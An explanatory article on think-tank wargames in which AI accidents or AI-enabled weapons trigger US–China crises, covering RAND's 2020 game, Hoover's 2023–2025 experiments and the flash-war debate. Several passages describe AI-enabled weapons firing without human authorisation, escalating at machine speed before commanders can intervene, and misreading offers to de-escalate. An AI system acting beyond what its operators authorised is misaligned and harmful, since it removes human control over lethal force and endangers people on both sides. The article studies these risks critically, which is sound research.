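# Think-tank wargames of US–China crises triggered by AI accidents or AI-enabled weapons

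## What these exercises are and the terms they use

A wargame is an exercise in which people play decision-makers in a conflict while the organisers record and discuss their choices. Since about 2020, American national-security think tanks, most of them in Washington, have run wargames in which an incident involving artificial intelligence (AI) brings the United States and China into confrontation. In some scenarios, an AI-enabled weapon, meaning one that uses AI to detect, select or engage targets, fires when nobody wanted it to. In others, nobody knows who caused a damaging incident, or large numbers of uncrewed ships and aircraft from both countries operate in the same stretch of sea. The organisers hope to learn whether AI makes such a crisis more likely to escalate, why the two governments misread each other during it, and whether agreements made beforehand would help.

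Researchers use games mainly because they have few better options. Panda and Reddie (2026) point out in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that there are no nuclear wars between states to observe. A game at least puts experienced people into a situation for which almost no real data exist.

### How a game runs

Most of these games are tabletop exercises (TTX), in which players talk through their responses to a written scenario. They do not simulate combat in detail, and if the scenario includes a battle, the organisers announce the result. Other wargames use maps, counters and rules, or computer models, to work out the results of combat. Staff at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) do not normally count exercises with real ships and equipment as wargaming.

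In practice, people use the terms "wargame" and "tabletop exercise" loosely. In *Does it Matter if You Call it a Wargame?*, Pournelle complains that much of what the Pentagon calls wargaming is not wargaming, and that the confusion wastes money and talent. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, uses both terms for the same two events. It is therefore safer to classify an exercise by what its players did than by its label.

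Wargames are played in rounds called moves. In each move, the players receive a situation, debate it and decide what to do, and the organisers then present the next situation. In a two-sided game, the rival is another team, so each team's decisions shape what the other faces. In many think-tank games, players take only one side. CSIS scripted the rival state's every step in advance, without telling the players, so that the rival moved closer to war over three rounds whatever they did. Game designers call this a 1.5-sided design. Teams are easier to compare because they all face the same provocations, but none of them can persuade the rival to de-escalate.

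An inject is an event that the organisers introduce during play, whatever the players have done. For example, in the wargame in *Human vs. Machine* (2024), which concerns a US–China crisis set in 2026, players first recommend a response to the crisis and set rules of engagement (orders on when and how a force may fire) for a new AI-enabled weapon. The organisers then tell every team, whether cautious or reckless, that the weapon did not perform as intended.

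How organisers use the decisions depends on the game's purpose. Panda and Reddie distinguish teaching games from analytical games. They divide analytical games into exploratory games, which open up a new problem, and games that organisers design to run many times so that they can draw inferences. An exploratory game is usually a discussion exercise in which one or a few groups work through the scenario. It produces observations about what worried people, where they disagreed, and which option they raised too late.

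An experimental game adds treatments, which are features of the scenario that the organisers vary at random between teams to see whether decisions change. *Human vs. Machine* varied the weapon's accuracy (high or low) and its crew's training (high or low), giving four combinations. For the second move, it also randomly assigned each team a China that wanted either to escalate or to keep the status quo. CSIS gave its two groups identical packets, except that only one group's included an intelligence estimate of how far the rival had built AI into its military and government. Each player then chose three responses from a menu of 24, so that the choices could be counted. If enough groups take part and those with different packets decide differently, the packets are the likely explanation. Specialists disagree about how many groups are enough.

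### Who runs the games and who plays

The most important organisations include RAND, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) and the Institute for Security and Technology. RAND, a nonprofit research institution based in Santa Monica, California, has studied escalation since the early Cold War. CNAS and CSIS are Washington think tanks with close ties to the defence establishment. The Institute for Security and Technology is a smaller think tank from the San Francisco Bay Area that works on the security risks of new technologies.

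The fifth is the Hoover Institution, a policy research centre at Stanford University. Its Wargaming and Crisis Simulation Initiative runs research games on US–China relations, cyber operations, nuclear weapons, AI and space. It uses games to train policymakers and keeps a public archive of designs and data so that others can replicate the games. Hoover also has offices in Washington, closer to the people it wants as players, and held a public panel there on AI and US–China crises in October 2025.

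The players are mostly current or former advisers to decision-makers. CSIS had 29 players, each with more than ten years of experience in national security. Keating (2026), in *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, describes a Hoover game that he joined as a journalist in Washington in the autumn of 2025. The other players were staffers from both parties and China specialists, and they played the vice chairs of the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces. Keating had to agree not to name or quote any of them. Such rules let people speak freely but make it hard for outsiders to check what happened.

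The larger limitation is the absence of Chinese participants. When Washington staffers play Chinese generals, or organisers script China's moves, the game reflects American beliefs about Beijing. Those beliefs are worth knowing because Americans would act on them in a real crisis, but they are weak evidence of what Chinese leaders would do.

### Three ways for the crisis to start

The scenarios use three different triggers, and each gives the players a different problem.

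- **A malfunction.** One side's AI-enabled weapon fires at the other side by mistake. The owner knows, or soon finds out, that nobody ordered the shot. The victim has only the owner's word for it, and the owner would say the same thing after a deliberate attack.
- **Misattribution.** Something goes badly wrong with an AI system, and one government wrongly blames the other. Attribution means establishing who or what caused an incident, and here it fails. The accused government cannot own up, because it did nothing, and its denial sounds like the denial of a guilty party.
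- **Autonomous forces at close quarters.** Uncrewed systems (vehicles or vessels with nobody aboard) from both sides patrol the same area, some of them with authority to fire. Nothing needs to break. Sacks (2023), in *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence*, imagines a naval blockade by machines whose code tells them to engage any foreign craft that comes within a set distance. An approaching captain who does not know the distance, or does not believe in it, can start a battle in which every machine works as its designers meant it to.

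In a real crisis, the triggers can be hard to tell apart. Sacks notes that an adversary could hack an autonomous weapon, so even the owner of a weapon that misfires may spend the first hours unsure whether a third party caused it. But the remedies differ, because better testing helps prevent malfunctions but does little for a government that is wrongly accused. For encounters between autonomous forces, the usual proposal is confidence-building measures, which are practices, such as notification or rules for encounters, meant to reduce accidents and misreading between rivals.

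### Accidental and inadvertent escalation

The RAND monograph *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008) defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. Because thresholds depend on each participant's perception, one side may not know where the other's lie.

Governments often escalate deliberately to gain an advantage, avoid defeat or send a warning. The wargames are mostly about two kinds of unintended escalation. Accidental escalation starts with an event nobody intended, such as a weapon misfiring or a pilot bombing the wrong building. Inadvertent escalation starts when one side acts deliberately but does not expect the other to see the act as escalatory.

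An invented example shows both accidental and inadvertent escalation. An American uncrewed patrol boat in the South China Sea mistakes a flare from a Chinese coastguard cutter for a missile launch and opens fire, killing three sailors. This escalation is accidental because nobody in the American chain of command wanted it. Beijing wants a measured reprisal that kills nobody, so it destroys the satellite that relayed the boat's instructions. But the satellite also carries American warnings of nuclear missile launches. Washington concludes that China is blinding it before a larger attack and raises the alert level of its nuclear forces. This step is inadvertent escalation, because China meant to destroy the satellite but did not mean to make Washington fear a larger attack. If Beijing had known about the satellite's warning role and destroyed it to frighten Washington, the escalation would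 have been deliberate.

The distinction is useful because the two kinds of escalation call for different precautions. More testing of the patrol boat, for example, would not have helped Beijing learn what the satellite was for. *Dangerous Thresholds* recommends training, discipline and suitable rules of engagement to guard against accidents. To guard against inadvertent escalation, it recommends that each side learn the other's thresholds and state its own.

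Published reports do not always distinguish accidental from inadvertent escalation. RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, states that the speed of autonomous systems led to "inadvertent escalation" in a wargame. Under the definitions used here, escalation is accidental if two machines exchange fire before any officer has decided to shoot. But RAND's word partly fits, because players in that game put their systems on different autonomous settings to signal resolve, and choosing a setting is a deliberate act that can have unforeseen consequences. With any report of machine-speed escalation, it helps to ask what the last human decision was and what the person making it expected to happen.

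### Human control and the "flash war"

A weapon with a human in the loop cannot fire until a person gives the order. With a human on the loop, the weapon can fire by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, it selects and attacks targets with nobody in a position to intervene.

American policy is strictest for nuclear weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) reports that the Pentagon promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to the president's decisions on nuclear use. For other weapons, Sacks cites a 2012 Pentagon directive requiring designs to allow humans appropriate oversight of the use of force, a looser standard than approval of each shot. He finds China's position more ambiguous. Beijing called for a ban on autonomous weapons in 2016, then a year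 later issued the national AI plan that underlies its development of such weapons.

The usual argument for keeping a person involved cites Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet watch officer whose early-warning system reported an American nuclear attack in 1983. He correctly judged that the machine was wrong and reported a malfunction. Horowitz, who retells the story, also explains that the next officer might do worse because people who have learned to trust a machine stop looking for its errors, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. An officer with a few seconds and one screen may formally be in the loop but add very little to the decision.

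The flash-war argument is about what happens when governments loosen this control because they fear being too slow. Paul Scharre of CNAS, a former Pentagon official, is its best-known advocate, and set it out in *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018), an article for Foreign Policy. A force that waits for human approval may lose to one that does not, so each side has reason to delegate more, even if both would prefer to keep people in charge. Scharre told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, worried that a rival whose machines made worse decisions might still win because they made them sooner. Once both sides have delegated, each side's machines react to the other's. Neither side can have tested how the two systems interact, because neither has access to the other's software. The machines could then escalate a small error or a hostile-looking manoeuvre,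 each responding more strongly to the other, before a commander on either side understands what is happening.

The model for this is the stock-market "flash crash" of May 2010. Trading programs responded to one another's moves without human intervention, and, as Keating recounts, the Dow Jones index lost nearly 9 per cent of its value within minutes and recovered it in less than an hour. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania puts the losses at about $1 trillion. Regulators afterwards brought in circuit breakers for individual stocks, which suspend trading when a price moves too fast. Scharre argues that battlefields have no such device. No authority can halt two opposing navies the way an exchange can halt all its traders, and the loss of a ship is permanent.

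CSIS objects that nobody had properly tested claims of this kind when it ran its games in 2023, and that such claims leave out the calming effect of better information. It adds that an algorithm trained on past crises would seldom predict war, since most crises do not end in one, and that senior leaders are unlikely to hand over all decisions in a crisis. Horowitz likewise thinks that leaders dislike limiting their own options and that militaries want weapons that work. Faster detection of a launch might also give a president more time to think.

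These objections are strongest for nuclear command, where the incentive to keep control is enormous. They are weaker against the flash war at sea, where a ship's defences may have seconds to stop a missile and the machines respond to incoming fire rather than to a forecast of war. Horowitz himself says the evidence does not yet settle how AI will affect nuclear stability. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, raise a slower version of the worry, arguing that present-day AI can speed up an escalation spiral and overwhelm leaders with information even while people still make every decision.

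### What a game can show

Wargames are best at showing how people reason. For example, Panda and Reddie note that a game can show which intelligence a player discounts and whether working in a team makes players more or less aggressive. Much of this emerges in the debrief, a discussion after play in which participants explain their thinking. A game can also reveal an option that everyone overlooked or show that two teams interpreted the same warning in opposite ways.

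A wargame cannot measure how probable a war is. If six teams out of ten end up at war after an AI weapon misfires, that result does not show how often such weapons will misfire or how often Beijing would reply angrily, because the organisers wrote the misfire into the scenario and perhaps the reply too. Randomly assigning teams to different versions of the scenario does not solve this. It can show that teams with a badly trained crew withdraw the weapon more often than teams with a good one, but both groups are still responding to a crisis that somebody wrote. Players also don't have to live with the consequences of their choices, which must make some decisions easier than they would be in office, though it is hard to say which.

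## RAND's first game of autonomous forces, published in 2020

In the two years before RAND published its game, people on both sides of the Pacific began to describe how AI might start a war that neither government wanted. Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), three American officers, opened an article for a National Defense University journal with an imagined history in which American and Chinese leaders authorise a limited nuclear exchange in the western Pacific on 17 May 2024. In the story, neither side had deployed fully autonomous weapons, and afterwards nobody, including the leaders, is sure what caused the exchange.

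Chinese officials told American visitors that they had similar worries. Gregory Allen, who wrote CNAS's *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019), travelled to China four times in the second half of 2018 and met diplomats, think-tank scholars and the heads of military AI research organisations. One official told him that AI would make governments readier to use force, since an attack is easier to order if nobody is likely to die in it. Others feared that misperception and unintended escalation would become more likely, because nobody had settled how states should use such systems.

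In The Verge's *China is worried an AI arms race could lead to accidental war*, Allen illustrates the problem with a drone. One side sends out an autonomous drone and the other shoots it down, each thinking little of its own act because nobody is aboard. Neither can be sure how the other interpreted its act. If a drone fires a warning shot at troops, they also cannot tell whether a commander ordered it or the software produced it. Allen told The Verge that an anonymous Chinese official had raised the scenario of "unintentional escalation related to the use of a drone".

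This testimony is second-hand, and officials talking to a visiting American have reasons to sound responsible. China was meanwhile exporting armed drones with considerable autonomy. In April 2018 it had also backed a worldwide ban on lethal autonomous weapons, but defined them so narrowly that, in Allen's view, the ban would have been useless. CNAS does not conclude from the exports that the officials were insincere, because governments have often lamented arms races while taking part in them. The official's argument about drones does not depend on his sincerity. If both sides see little harm in risking or destroying uncrewed systems, they may fight over them more readily, and researchers can use a game to explore what happens next.

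### The forces and their settings

Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND observed that deterrence had always meant people dissuading other people, and they used a wargame to explore what would change once machines made some of the decisions. The game was set in a future East Asia where China, the United States and American allies including Japan and South Korea had all fielded large numbers of autonomous systems. Neither China nor the United States had such forces deployed forward at the time. Junichi Fukuda recounted the game move by move in a December 2020 article for the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese policy institute.

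China left many battlefield decisions to AI and had a centralised decision-support system called Laoshi, but its fleet was less modern and still crewed. On the other side, Japan and the United States mostly kept people in charge of decisions and put machines in places where they might be shot at.

The report sorts autonomous systems by whether they have a body that moves and whether they decide at machine speed. Fukuda works through the four combinations:

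- **Software at machine speed.** A program that defends a network against cyberattack has to react before a person could, so people are out of the loop.
- **Software at human speed.** A command system that fuses data and advises an officer leaves the decision to the officer. This limits the risk of escalation, although the officer may not understand the basis for the advice.
- **Moving systems at machine speed.** Missile defences and the systems that protect armoured vehicles from rockets belong here. The risk is fairly low while they only intercept incoming fire, and may be higher for offensive weapons.
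- **Moving systems at human speed.** Loitering weapons, which search an area for targets before attacking, and some drone swarms are slow enough for a person to approve their attacks. Fukuda expects this kind to become the most common.

The same weapon can operate at different levels of autonomy. A missile-defence crew, for example, can supervise the system, ready to intervene, or let it run with no human involved. Players in RAND's game could therefore signal their intentions by changing how much autonomy they gave their weapons, without moving a ship.

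### How the fighting started

The game opened with China declaring that it would impose its will on the region. The United States responded with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from the Laoshi system. This did little harm because China's carriers were not modern enough to depend heavily on it. Japan and the United States then held large exercises around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan administers and China claims, and set the missile defences on their warships to full autonomy. China watched the exercises but took no action.

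China then followed its AI's instructions and sent a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The Americans could not see the point of this, and the blockade failed. China escalated to unrestricted submarine warfare, using AI and ship-based drones to keep Japanese civilian ships from leaving port. An uncrewed Japanese cargo ship was sunk. When Japan and the United States sent anti-submarine forces, China shot down their uncrewed aircraft.

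Up to this point nobody had died. Japan and the United States decided that China's behaviour was unacceptable and sank a crewed Chinese submarine. China retaliated with a full-scale missile attack on the Japanese and American fleets around the Senkakus, causing damage and casualties despite the missile defences. The fleets withdrew out of range and China declared victory. The game stopped there, but the American side said it would have considered attacking China's carriers if play had continued.

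The turning point, the sinking of the submarine, was deliberate, but the stage before it looks inadvertent. Fukuda suggests that China may have seen its submarine campaign as low-risk because its targets had no crews. The other side still counted those losses and the blockade towards a limit it had not announced. This fits the definition of inadvertent escalation and is close to what the Chinese official had described to Allen.

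### Crews as a deterrent

RAND's first insight from the game was that crewed systems may deter attacks better than uncrewed ones. An attacker who kills a crew can expect the victim's government to come under pressure to retaliate, whereas the owner of a destroyed machine loses some money and perhaps some pride. In the game, China attacked uncrewed systems first, and it might have hesitated if the anti-submarine aircraft had carried crews. The game could not confirm this because nobody played a version with crewed aircraft.

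Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist, had made almost exactly this comparison in 2017. Military Times' *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more conflicts?* (2019) reports that he randomly assigned 28 people with military experience to seven teams and had every team respond to the same shootdown. Three teams learned that the aircraft was an MC-12 Liberty and that its four crew members were dead. All three approved strikes on the forces of the fictional country responsible, and two also sent troops into its territory to recover the wreckage and the bodies. The teams that had lost a drone were much more restrained and often discussed the loss flippantly.

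Seven teams is a small sample, and nothing suggests that the drone made its own decisions. But the difference was large, and it supports RAND's reasoning about deterrence, because a rival who expects this kind of restraint has less to fear from shooting at drones. It also shows that drones have an advantage, since their owner can let a loss go unanswered. Uncrewed systems may therefore make a first attack more likely but retaliation less likely.

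The RAND game shows when that restraint can end. Lin-Greenberg's teams responded to one shootdown, whereas the Japanese and American players had faced a blockade, a sunken cargo ship and the loss of at least one aircraft, possibly several, during a submarine campaign. They had lost no lives when they sank the submarine. A rival that has got away with destroying one drone could easily make the mistake of assuming it will get away with destroying a fifth.

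RAND's second insight was that replacing crewed American systems with uncrewed ones may not look to allies like a weaker commitment. One reason to expect otherwise is that American forces stationed abroad reassure an ally partly because an attack on the ally would probably kill Americans and so bring the United States into the war. If machines replaced the crews, Tokyo or Seoul might suspect that Washington was preparing to stay out.

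This can be true even if crews deter better, because the ally and the rival are judging different things. China has to guess what would follow if it destroyed an American aircraft. Japan wants to know whether the United States will fight, and in the game it did, which makes the game an easy test of reassurance. Reassurance is harder in peacetime, when a government announces that it is bringing its crews home and sending drones instead, and the ally has to judge whether that government would keep its promise to fight. RAND still lists reassurance among the things that autonomous systems could affect.

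### Autonomy settings as signals

Perhaps the most original observation in the report is that players used autonomy settings to show resolve. The clearest case in Fukuda's account is the exercise around the Senkakus. By putting missile defences on full autonomy, a player signals to a rival that the ships will shoot back at once, with no officer who might lose his nerve. This is an old way to make a threat believable, by visibly giving up the option of backing down.

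A rival can see a second aircraft carrier on satellite photographs, but a warship looks the same whether a person or a program controls its missile launchers. The owner therefore has to announce that a program is in control, and the rival has to believe it. If the rival does not notice or believe the announcement, the owner has taken on the risk of an automatic shot without gaining any deterrence.

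It isn't clear that the signal worked in the game either. China left the exercise alone, but that might have been because the autonomous defences deterred it or, just as easily, because it didn't want to attack a large fleet that day. It next moved against a port, where the fleet's missile defence settings made no difference.

### Did machine speed cause the escalation?

RAND's best-known finding, that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game, is also the hardest to match to events in the game. Fukuda identifies no move in which machines fired on each other before anyone could stop them. He attributes the escalation instead to the Americans' failure to work out the aim of the Chinese AI's actions, and to the fact that the cargo ship and the aircraft were psychologically easy to attack because nobody was aboard. The missile defences worked at machine speed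 in the last battle, but China had already decided to retaliate by then.

The worry about speed therefore rests more on argument than on this sequence of moves. Burgess Laird, who contributed to the report, makes the argument in RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020), a commentary on US–Russian crises. He argues that a government facing weapons that can strike at machine speed may fear losing much of its force in the first blow, which gives it a reason to strike first. Laird shares the worry about a flash war, in which events move too fast for leaders to keep up. He adds that acting faster than the enemy can decide is far more dangerous against a country with nuclear weapons than against Iraq or Serbia. CNAS (2021) found the same concern among Chinese scholars, who speak of a battlefield "singularity", and among Americans, some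 of whom call it "hyperwar".

RAND's own explanation of the game puts less weight on speed alone. According to Fukuda, it compares forces by whether people or machines mainly make the decisions and which of them are mainly present on the battlefield. Escalation is least likely when people decide and machines are present, because someone can intervene and the losses are bearable. It is most likely when machines decide and people are present, because nobody can stop an unforeseen step and the enemy's reply kills people, which creates pressure to retaliate. Japan and the United States were close to the first arrangement, and China was close to the second.

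The safer arrangement had a drawback, in that Japan and the United States mostly reacted while China chose when to escalate. RAND concluded that the two allies would have to take this into account when deciding how far to keep people in the loop. However, the game does not establish that human control made them reactive. China opened by declaring that it would impose its will on the region, and a side with that aim would tend to hold the initiative whatever weapons it had. The Japanese and American players were also not always the more cautious side, since the United States carried out the first attack, in cyberspace, and the two allies together caused the first deaths.

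### Why a machine may miss an offer to stop

RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding deterrence signals, particularly those meant to de-escalate. Laird explains that if one side reduces its attacks to show restraint or leave room for talks, an autonomous weapon programmed to exploit every tactical opportunity might treat the lull as a chance to press forward. It could also mistake a show of resolve meant to discourage an attack for preparations to launch one.

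De-escalation is especially easy to miss because it often consists of holding back. Sensors can detect a missile launch, but recognising restraint requires knowing that the other side could have launched and asking why it didn't. The reason may be in a speech or phone call that the weapon's software never receives. As partial remedies, designers could program a weapon to hold fire when the enemy does, and a commander who recognises the offer to de-escalate can order the machines to stop if there is time and communications still work. Laird acknowledges that people also misread such signals.

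The game provides little direct evidence here. In Fukuda's account, nobody makes an offer that a machine then ignores. The closest thing to de-escalation is the withdrawal of the Japanese and American fleets at the end, which China took as a victory.

The same problem appears in RAND's broader scheme of who has to understand whom. Traditionally, the people on one side had to understand the people on the other. If both sides also have machines that make decisions, there are four parties and six pairs:

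- the people on the two sides
- each side's people and their own machines (two pairs)
- each side's people and the other side's machines (two pairs)
- the machines on the two sides

A misunderstanding within any pair can cause trouble, as the single-destroyer blockade shows. American players had to interpret an order from a Chinese AI and could not find a purpose in it. If a Chinese admiral had chosen the port, they could have used what they knew of Chinese strategy to consider what he wanted. With an AI, they also had to consider that there might be no message. The Chinese commanders might not have been able to explain the order either, since, as Fukuda notes, people may not understand how their own machines reach decisions, let alone how an opponent's machines do.

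### The players' choices and the rules

The important escalations seem to have been the players' choices. Players could have called off the submarine campaign after the blockade failed, or responded to the loss of the aircraft with something less than sinking a crewed submarine. Teams could order a cyberattack or a blockade, but the rules or the organisers must have determined whether it worked. If the cyberattack had crippled the carrier, or the one-ship blockade had succeeded, China would have faced a different decision in the next move.

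A more serious problem is that a person or a rule almost certainly stood in for the Chinese AI in a game from before 2020, so its strange order reflects somebody's idea of how such a system would behave. The Americans' confusion may have been real, but it tells us little about how often an actual command system would give orders that baffle an enemy. The game is also weak evidence about speed. People who take turns and talk cannot act in milliseconds, so autonomous weapons get ahead of their commanders in a game like this only if the rules or the organisers let them.

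RAND describes the report as "exploratory" and an "initial examination", and it words most of its conclusions as things that "may" or "could" happen. It states the finding on speed more firmly, but that finding describes what happened in the game. RAND also recommends playing more scenarios, at both the operational and the strategic level, and assessing whether new weapons and new ways of using them could cause escalation. Fukuda adds a warning that a wargame depends on its participants, and so cannot show what China and the United States would actually do.

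To find out whether autonomy caused the escalation, RAND would have needed several groups to play the original game and several others to face the same Chinese declaration with ordinary crewed forces on both sides. Blockades and submarine attacks on merchant shipping are much older than AI, and it is quite possible that players with crewed forces would have fired missiles too.

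## The Hoover games of a misfiring AI weapon near Taiwan, 2023–2025

After RAND published a single run of play, researchers at Stanford University and its Hoover Institution wrote a short crisis scenario and played it with dozens of teams, changing a few details at random. Play ran from 8 August 2023 to 19 November 2024, with people from government, the armed forces, industry and universities (Schneider, Lamparth and Trinkunas, *AI GONE AWRY Game, 2023-2024*, 2024). *Human vs. Machine* reported the results, first for 107 players in 21 teams and then, in a revised version, for 214 players in 48 teams.

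### Fishing boats around a carrier

The Hoover Institution's briefing for players, *U.S.-PRC Crisis Simulation*, sets the crisis in 2026. In April, an unusually large group of Chinese bombers enters the zone in which Taiwan monitors approaching aircraft. In May, Washington announces that it will supply the island with missiles and long-range artillery, and analysts warn that up to 1,000 American advisers and trainers would have to stay there to integrate the weapons with Taiwan's forces. China responds in June with exercises that resemble a rehearsal for invasion. The United States then sends the carrier USS Ronald Reagan and its escorts from Japan towards the Taiwan Strait.

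China shadows the carrier group with warships, coastguard cutters and its maritime militia, a state-run force of fishing boats and other civilian-looking vessels. The militia boats manoeuvre dangerously close to the group, while Chinese fighters lock their missile systems onto American ships and aircraft and then unlock them. The boats crowd more closely around a destroyer that is trying to return to port with a mechanical fault. When a helicopter brings the destroyer extra guards, militiamen shoot at it with light weapons. Nobody is hurt, and the American commander decides not to fire back.

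The players now act as the second tier of the American government: the deputy secretaries of state and defence, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the head of US forces in the Indo-Pacific and two others. They must recommend to the president a course of action for the next seven days, mostly using forces already in the region. With 214 players in 48 teams, the average team had four or five members for six roles, so some teams must have had unfilled roles. The briefing also includes instructions to cooperate and to leave out rivalry between the armed services. This keeps the teams comparable, though a real committee would probably spend part of its meeting on such disputes.

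### The weapon and its settings

The carrier group's commander wants permission to switch on a new AI-enabled defence system. The system links the defences of every ship in the group, tells friend from foe and decides which targets to engage first. It has passed all its tests, but nobody has used it in a crisis. It can run with a human in the loop or fire by itself. According to the briefing, the second mode makes it 25 to 30 per cent more effective in combat because it engages targets faster.

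The briefing encourages players to use the machine. Players read that the crews are overloaded and that the existing human-operated defences respond too slowly. The president's priorities, in order, are to protect American service members, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalating the crisis with China. A team that keeps a person in the loop therefore gives up a stated military advantage, mainly for the sake of the president's third priority.

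Teams choose from seven orders and may select as many as they like. Four set when the ships may shoot: at any Chinese vessel that comes close, only after someone has fired on them, only with the president's approval, or never. The other three determine who controls the weapon. The AI can choose the target and fire, the AI can choose the target and a person can fire, or a person can do both. A team could, for example, tell the ships to hold fire unless fired upon but let the AI choose targets if shooting starts.

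The organisers assigned three features of the scenario at random:

| Feature | First version | Second version | Players learn it in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon's accuracy at assessing threats in tests | 70–85 per cent | 95–99 per cent | Move one |
| Crew training | Computer-based for everyone, hands-on for some | Extensive, including practice under high stress | Move one |
| China's posture | Wants to escalate | Wants to keep the status quo | Move two |

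### After the weapon fires

In the second move, every team learns that the president has used the system, whatever the team recommended. After three days and hundreds of incidents, a destroyer connected to the system opens fire on militia boats near the carrier group and causes heavy Chinese casualties. Chinese social media users call the dead fishermen heroes and demand that Beijing punish the United States. America's allies say nothing and wait to see what Washington will do.

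*Human vs. Machine* says the weapon did not perform as intended, but the players' script doesn't say whether a sailor approved the shot. The boats had also been behaving dangerously for days, and militiamen had already fired at an American helicopter. Players could therefore imagine different accidents. For example, the software might have fired without permission, or it might have recommended a bad target to a tired officer who agreed. Only the first would strictly be a failure of human control, and each would call for a different explanation to Beijing.

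The next events depend on which version of China the team has been assigned. In the escalating version, American intelligence reports a secret speech in which Xi Jinping says the time is ripe to take Taiwan. Beijing declares the seas around the island its internal waters and starts regulating all flights in and out. In the status quo version, Beijing condemns the shooting, calls for calm and announces large military exercises. American intelligence sees no new deployments, and the carrier group reports that the militia and coastguard vessels have left the area.

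The team then chooses its response from a second list, again ticking as many options as it likes. The options range from diplomacy and economic incentives through sanctions, cyber operations and special forces to an attack or an invasion. The game ends there, without a Chinese response, so the data show how forceful the American plans were but not whether any would have led to war.

### Only China's posture made a measurable difference

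China's posture had a statistically significant effect on what the human teams chose, but the weapon's accuracy and its crew's training did not. In the earlier version of the paper, with 21 teams, accuracy appeared to have an effect, but it fell short of the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

The posture result is unsurprising because the two versions describe almost separate crises. In one, the boats have left and nobody is moving troops, while in the other, China is taking control of Taiwan's sea and air traffic. The result is still a useful check on the experiment, because it shows that a design with 48 teams and a tick-box form can detect a large difference.

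The researchers wanted to compare people with language models, so the paper's text reports human choices mostly as differences from the models' choices. One of the few things it measures for people alone is their consistency between moves. The researchers labelled each option aggressive or de-escalatory. Teams that had been aggressive in the first move had a 0.94 probability of being aggressive in the second, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.86 to 1. Teams that had been de-escalatory had a probability of 0.65, with an interval of 0.50 to 0.78.

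In the first move, the researchers count even full human control of targeting and firing as aggressive. In the second, they count everything except diplomacy and economic incentives as aggressive, including defending the fleet and gathering foreign intelligence, so 0.94 doesn't mean that 94 per cent of those teams attacked China. The researchers call the labels subjective and use them only to compare groups. The gap between 0.94 and 0.65 is more informative, because it suggests that teams arrived with a disposition and kept it after the accident. But nobody assigned that disposition at random, so it could reflect who happened to sit together or how the discussion began.

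### How large a difference could 48 teams reveal?

"No effect" in a table like this means the researchers could not distinguish the difference from chance. How much that tells us depends on how large a difference they could have detected. Each team hands in one form, so the experiment has 48 decisions, not 214. If half the teams read about an accurate weapon and half about an inaccurate one, the experiment compares two groups of about 24 teams.

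Suppose that half of the teams with the less accurate weapon let the AI choose targets. For the experiment to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the influence of accuracy, the share among the other teams would have to be about 85 per cent. The calculation starts with the standard error of the difference between the two shares, which measures how much that difference would vary by luck alone:

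√(0.50 × 0.50 / 24 + 0.85 × 0.15 / 24) ≈ 0.125

The difference has to be about 2.8 times as large as this, or 35 percentage points (2.8 × 0.125 = 0.35). The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the conventional 5 per cent significance threshold, and 0.84, for an 80 per cent chance of passing it. A gap of that size is roughly 12 out of 24 teams against 20 out of 24. Stricter tests designed for small samples would need a somewhat larger gap.

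Much smaller differences would matter to a government. If a better test score persuaded an extra 20 per cent of teams to let the AI choose targets, an experiment of this size would detect the effect only about three times in ten. To raise that chance to 80 per cent, Hoover would have needed about 90 teams in each group, or some 800 players in total at the same team size. The earlier version had 21 teams, so it was likely to detect only a shift from half of the teams to nearly all of them. The tendency it reported could therefore be a real effect that the sample was too small to confirm.

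Still, the sample is large for a wargame with experts. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, a War on the Rocks article by people who run such games, says that most of the supposedly analytic wargames it reviewed had not adequately measured statistical significance or run enough control games. It attributes the small number of runs to real limits on resources. Every additional team takes several busy people away from their jobs.

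The experiment gives some reason to doubt very large effects. If training had led most teams to delegate to a well-trained crew and hardly any to a badly trained one, the results from 48 teams would probably have shown it. But the experiment doesn't support the claim that officials ignore accuracy or training when they set rules of engagement. The language models in the same study did respond to accuracy, though with a larger sample of 80 simulated games for each model.

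Accuracy may also really have made little difference, but for reasons that would not carry over to other weapons. Players may have found both versions too risky, since even a system that is right 95 to 99 per cent of the time can make many errors when there are many boats. Or they may have expected a person in the loop to catch the mistakes of either version. In that case, accuracy could still matter a great deal for a weapon that has to fire without human approval.

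These possibilities bear on the flash-war argument, which assumes that governments will hand over more control as the machines improve. A version of the Hoover experiment with enough teams could test part of that assumption by varying the weapon's accuracy and speed and counting how many teams hand over control of firing. The current experiment is too small to provide much evidence for or against the assumption.

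The treatment tested whether training changed the advice of senior officials, but training may have more influence on the sailor who has to accept or reject the machine's recommendation. In *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of AI, with Joshua Keating* (2026), a Lawfare podcast by Anderson, Keating and Patja, Keating mentions recent research in which West Point cadets who had taken a course on AI were less prone to automation bias than the general public.

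### The same accident from the Chinese side

Hoover kept running the game after the experiment. For the Washington session in autumn 2025, the organisers reversed the countries' roles, so a Chinese fleet asked to switch on its AI. Keating, who described the session for Vox in *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, was in a group that played the vice chairs of the Central Military Commission and advised Xi Jinping.

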